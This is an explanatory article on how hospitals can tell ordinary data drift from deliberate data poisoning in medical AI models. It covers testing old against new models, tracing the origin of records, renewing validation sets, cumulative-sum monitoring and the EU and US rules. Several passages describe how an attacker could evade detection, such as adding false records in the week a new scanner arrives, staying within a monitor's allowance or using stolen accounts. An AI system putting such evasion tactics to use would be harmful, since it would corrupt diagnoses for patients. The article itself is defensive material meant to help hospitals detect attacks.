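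## How can a hospital tell an attack from ordinary change in its data?

A model can lose accuracy because patients, equipment or medical practice have changed since it was trained. This change, called data drift, can set off the same alarms as a poisoning attack. A hospital can narrow down the cause by testing old and new models on the same patients and by tracing where suspect records came from. The most reliable test is to check whether the records are true, because an attacker has to add false records, while drift comes from true records of patients who differ from earlier ones.

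### How ordinary change lowers accuracy

New equipment can change a diagnostic model's results without any attack. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested Google's mammography software on images of 115,973 women from five British screening services. The software would have recalled 6.3% of women for further tests on one manufacturer's older machine and 10.9% on the same manufacturer's newer machine.

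The team then ran the software on new patients at two London services in the winter of 2023–24. The software recalls a woman when her score passes a threshold, which the team had set using data from around 2016. It recalled 11.3% and 12.3% of women at the two services, while the first human reader recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. After about two weeks the team adjusted the threshold, and the software's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. The software still ranked women by risk about as well as before, so the main fault was the outdated threshold.

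A model's performance can also fall when doctors change how they order tests. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, studied a model that predicts whether a patient will die in hospital within two weeks, using records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. They measured its performance by AUROC, the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a patient who dies than to one who survives (0.5 is no better than guessing). At one hospital, doctors changed how often they ordered two blood tests, BNP and D-dimer, and AUROC for patients with respiratory diseases fell by 0.12. But the team detected no shift when two other hospitals switched to a more sensitive test for heart damage, so a hospital can't assume that every new test harms its model.

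Sometimes a hospital's data change only because its record-keeping does. *From prediction to practice* (2026) describes a model that predicts which patients will miss an MRI appointment. Its AUROC fell from 0.65 to 0.61 in a live test, which the researchers attribute partly to drift. The most informative attribute was the recorded reason for the appointment, and the share of appointments with no reason given fell from about 14% to about 5% over the years. New diagnosis codes, which *Resilient Artificial Intelligence in Health* recommends monitoring, could do more damage. If a hospital introduced a new code for hypothyroidism and its software recorded every unfamiliar code as "normal", the training set would accumulate flipped labels even though nobody had attacked it.

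Treatments and diseases also change. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* gives the example of a model trained to predict COVID-19 deaths before there was a vaccine, which would overestimate the risk afterwards. In *Prediction of antimicrobial resistance from MALDI-TOF mass spectra using machine learning*, models that predict which antibiotics will fail became less accurate within 6 to 12 months, possibly because the bacteria had changed.

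### Testing old and new models on the same patients

If nobody has retrained a model, new false records can't have caused a fall in its accuracy, because the model hasn't learned from them. Kelly and colleagues changed only the threshold between their tests, so newly poisoned data could not have caused the extra recalls. An older backdoor could still cause sudden errors once somebody starts adding its trigger to patients' records.

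After retraining, the hospital can test both the last trusted model and the new one on the fixed validation set and on some recent patients with separately confirmed diagnoses. The accuracies below are invented.

| Cause | Old model, fixed set | New model, fixed set | Old model, recent patients | New model, recent patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Drift | 95% | 93% | 89% | 94% |
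| Poisoning | 95% | 90% | 95% | 90% |

If the data has drifted, the new model does better than the old one on recent patients, whereas a poisoned model does worse on both recent patients and the fixed set. The old model's accuracy on the fixed set should never change, because neither the model nor the patients in the set have changed. If it does, somebody has altered one of them or the software has a fault.

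The fixed validation set alone could mislead the hospital. Suppose the laboratory adopts a TSH test that reads 30% higher, and retraining moves the decision tree's threshold from 10 to 13. The new model classifies today's patients correctly, but it will label people in the fixed set with a TSH of 11 or 12 as healthy, because their readings came from the old test. It will therefore appear to have started missing hypothyroidism.

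Small drops in performance after retraining are also normal. *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay* (2026) describes models that were each trained on one year of Hong Kong records, from 2008 to 2017, and tested on the same patients from 2018. AUROC was 0.852 with the 2008 data, 0.881 with the 2013 data and 0.878 with the 2017 data. The model trained on the newest records was not the best, though nothing in the paper suggests an attack.

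In radiology, Abtahi and colleagues want staff to investigate disagreements, including those between the current model and its earlier versions. Radiologists would look for a pattern in particular groups of patients. If clean retraining changes about 2% of answers, as in the earlier example, they would have about 200 cases to review for every 10,000 patients.

### Tracing the suspect records

Rebuilding the model without one batch of records at a time, as described earlier, can also single out a clinic or hospital, but that does not prove an attack. In the Toronto study, the best model for one hospital came from leaving out another hospital's records. These two hospitals differed most in their share of patients in a category made up mainly of people in palliative care, which may be why one hospital's records did not improve the model for the other.

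The timing and source of a change also give clues to its cause. A new scanner should affect every patient it scans from the day it is installed, whereas false records are more likely to share a user account or an imported file. Subasri and colleagues dated changes by comparing a model's outputs in a moving 14-day window with its outputs on earlier data. They found no shift over the COVID-19 pandemic as a whole, but the 14-day window revealed one in April 2020, during the first wave and lockdown. A hospital can compare such a date with its records of new equipment, software updates and staff changes. An attacker who knows this may add false records in the week a new scanner arrives.

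Even a very unlikely pattern can have an innocent explanation. In the earlier group of 50 patients with high TSH and low thyroid hormones, 20% were labelled "healthy". Suppose a clinic sends records for 12 new patients like them, and nine are labelled "healthy". At the earlier rate, chance would produce nine or more only about once in 16,000 times. But the clinic may treat people recovering from severe illness, which can temporarily disturb these values in people with healthy thyroids. Staff would have to check the patients' notes or repeat the blood tests to find out.

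This kind of search requires a reliable history of each record. *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) recommends that only trusted users should be able to change or validate training data, and that the system should log what each user does. An attacker who uses several stolen accounts would be harder to trace. The paper also suggests varying when and where an organisation collects its data, so that it relies less on any one untrusted source.

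### Renewing the validation set

A validation set from 2016 contains no images from a scanner the hospital bought in 2020. A model could misread every image from that scanner and still pass validation, and an attacker who knew this could target those patients. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (2026) points out that most studies of screening software have used one site and one device, so a hospital can't rely on published accuracy to judge how a model performs on its new scanner.

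The hospital therefore has to add recent patients to the test, but an attacker is most likely to have invented the newest records. It can reduce the risk by choosing patients at random after their records are complete, so that nobody can plan to get a false record selected. Someone with no role in collecting the training data should then confirm each diagnosis without seeing the model's answer. For thyroid patients, this could mean repeating the blood test, which would be impossible if the patient were invented. The hospital must also keep these patients out of the training set, or the test will become too easy.

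The hospital can also use this procedure to search for poisoning. If 31 of its 300 new records are false and it confirms 40 of the 300 at random, it has about a 99% chance of finding at least one false record. If the same 31 were among 3,000 new records, the chance would be only about 34%.

If the hospital replaces a fifth of the set each year, the last trusted model will disagree with the diagnoses of some new patients. Staff should recheck those diagnoses, but they shouldn't exclude a patient from the set for that reason alone. Otherwise the set will include only people who resemble the old patients, and it will miss the changes it is meant to reveal. The retired patients' records are still worth keeping for comparisons between old and new models.

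### Finding a slow decline

Drift and poisoning can both lower accuracy so slowly that no single update looks alarming. In *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* (2026), the model's AUROC fell without retraining from 0.852 in 2019 to 0.799 in 2024, an average of about 0.01 a year. A hospital that compared each month only with the previous one would probably never notice the decline.

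Comparing each retrained model only with its predecessor has the same weakness. If the alarm requires a fall of one point and accuracy falls by half a point at every update, the alarm will never sound, even after ten updates have lowered accuracy by five points.

A cumulative sum, a method from industrial quality control, adds up the shortfalls from a fixed reference value instead. The hospital chooses an allowance, which is a small shortfall it is willing to ignore, and a total that triggers an alarm. After each test it calculates

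new sum = old sum + reference − allowance − accuracy,

and sets the sum to zero if the result is negative. The next example has a reference of 95%, an allowance of 0.25 points and an alarm at 2 points.

| Update | Accuracy | Fall from previous model | Added to the sum | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.5% | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 94.0% | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 93.5% | 0.5 | 1.25 | 2.25 |

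The third update raises the alarm, although each model was only half a point worse than the one before.

The method also works well despite random variation between tests. If each test used a new random sample of 2,000 patients, these settings would cause roughly one false alarm in 400 tests, or about one every 30 years with monthly testing. A sudden, lasting fall of 1.25 points would trigger an alarm after two or three tests on average.

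An attacker can still hide within the allowance. With 2,000 validation patients, an allowance of 0.25 percentage points is five patients. If 100 patients are ill and the clean model misses five of them, a poisoned model could miss ten without making the sum grow. The hospital should therefore keep a separate sum for sensitivity, with a larger allowance because sensitivity is measured on fewer patients.

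The choice of metric also affects whether a hospital detects slow drift. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* (2026), the AUROC of an unchanged model was 0.860 in training and averaged 0.875 over the next six years. But its average error in predicting the number of beds needed each day rose from 0.04 to 7.42. The model still ranked patients well, though its estimates of their risk had become inaccurate.

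A cumulative sum can't distinguish drift from poisoning, and retraining, the usual remedy for drift, could make poisoning worse. The paediatric model kept an AUROC of 0.838 in 2024 when the researchers retrained it every week, but frequent retraining also lets false records take effect sooner. Retraining mainly on recent data can also increase their share of the training set. In the earlier example, 31 false records would be about 1% of the whole training set but 10% of the latest 300 records.

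Subasri and colleagues got their best results by retraining the model on the previous 60 days of data after detecting a shift. They report that this raised AUROC by 0.44 during the pandemic compared with an unchanged model. The figure seems implausible. AUROC can't exceed 1, so the unchanged model would have had to score 0.56 or less.

### Diagnoses that arrive late or never

All these comparisons need true diagnoses, some of which take years to arrive. For antibiotic resistance, the laboratory's reference result may be available within 24 hours. In the mammography study, 2,001 women had a cancer that was found within 39 months, but doctors found only 876 of these cancers at the original screening. A hospital that judged the software straight away would have known about fewer than half of the cancers.

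Those early cases can also be unrepresentative. The software detected 91.3% of the cancers found at screening, but only 54.1% of all the cancers found within 39 months. Some of the later cancers may not have been visible at screening. Doctors had missed others that the software flagged, including a quarter of the cancers that appeared between screenings.

While waiting for outcomes, Kelly and colleagues monitored the software's recall rate and compared it with human readers' rate. If both rates change together, the patients have probably changed. If only the software's rate changes, the software or its inputs are a more likely cause. But recall rates varied a lot from week to week. The team estimates that a reasonably precise check of sensitivity in one group of women would require 10,000 to 15,000 examinations, more than the whole eight-week trial provided.

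If a hospital gives a confirming test only to patients the model flags, it never learns about the ill patients the model misses. In the earlier example of 10,000 patients, the clean model flags 475 of the 500 ill people and the poisoned one flags 350. Every known case is then one the model flagged, so its apparent sensitivity is 100% both before and after the attack. The hospital might mistake the fall from 475 diagnoses to 350 for a decline in the disease.

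The hospital can avoid this by testing a random sample of the patients the model has cleared. Among 500 of them, it would expect to find one or two who are ill if the model is clean and about eight if it is poisoned. Such testing is practical with a thyroid blood test but not with a biopsy.

Treatment can also distort the outcomes. Suppose a model flags 100 patients as likely to die, and 40 of them would die with ordinary care. Doctors treat them more intensively and save 20. The model now looks less accurate because doctors acted on its warning, and the records contain 20 deaths instead of 40. If the hospital retrains the model on these outcomes, it will underestimate the risk to such patients under ordinary care. The effect is like that of an attacker changing 20 labels from "died" to "survived", even though every record is accurate.

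In the London trial, the software's answers did not influence care, so they could not change the outcomes. A hospital can test a new model in the same way before doctors start to use it. Once they do, the hospital should record which treatments followed the model's advice and, where possible, judge the model by tests from before treatment, because treatment can change the results. For example, a hypothyroid patient may have a normal TSH a few months after starting thyroxine.

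### What the rules require

The EU's AI Act, as it appears in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), explicitly requires providers of high-risk systems, usually the companies that develop them, to take measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning. Providers must also monitor their systems after sale and correct any that no longer comply. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, only a narrow category of medical devices that manufacturers can certify themselves may avoid being classed as high-risk.

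The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) has postponed these duties until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, and until 2 December 2027 for a separate list of high-risk uses. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Team-NB, an association of organisations that certify medical devices, says the Act's requirements will still apply directly to medical devices. However, the European Commission must specify by August 2027 where other EU product laws already offer equal protection, and it may limit the Act's requirements in those cases.

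Systems already in use before these dates come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change, a deadline that may apply to some public hospitals. If routine retraining doesn't count as a significant change, other older models could stay outside the rules for longer.

A hospital that builds a model for its own patients can be a provider under the Act. A hospital can also become a provider by substantially modifying a commercial model, for example by retraining it in a way the original assessment did not foresee, if the change affects the model's compliance. The hospital would then take over the company's duties, but the company would still have to give it information and technical help.

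In the United States, a manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), describing the changes it intends to make to a model, including retraining, and how it will test them. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time. The FDA's guidance on these plans and on device cybersecurity contains recommendations, but federal law requires makers of connected devices to have a plan for finding and fixing security weaknesses after sale.

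Rules like these would probably help expose an attack that causes many wrong diagnoses, provided the true diagnoses reach the manufacturer. They are less likely to reveal a backdoor, because the planned accuracy tests would usually miss it. Abtahi and colleagues note that regulators rarely require tests against deliberate attacks. The article of the AI Act that names poisoning calls for measures against it but does not prescribe a particular test. In most cases, the Act requires providers to keep a system's automatic logs for only six months, while many attacks are estimated to take 6 to 12 months to detect.

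Monitoring also takes staff and usable records. Maintaining a model requires both money and expertise, according to the antibiotic study. Eight of the nine British screening services that Kelly and colleagues interviewed still used paper to guide each woman's case through the reading process, and monitoring software can't read paper worksheets.
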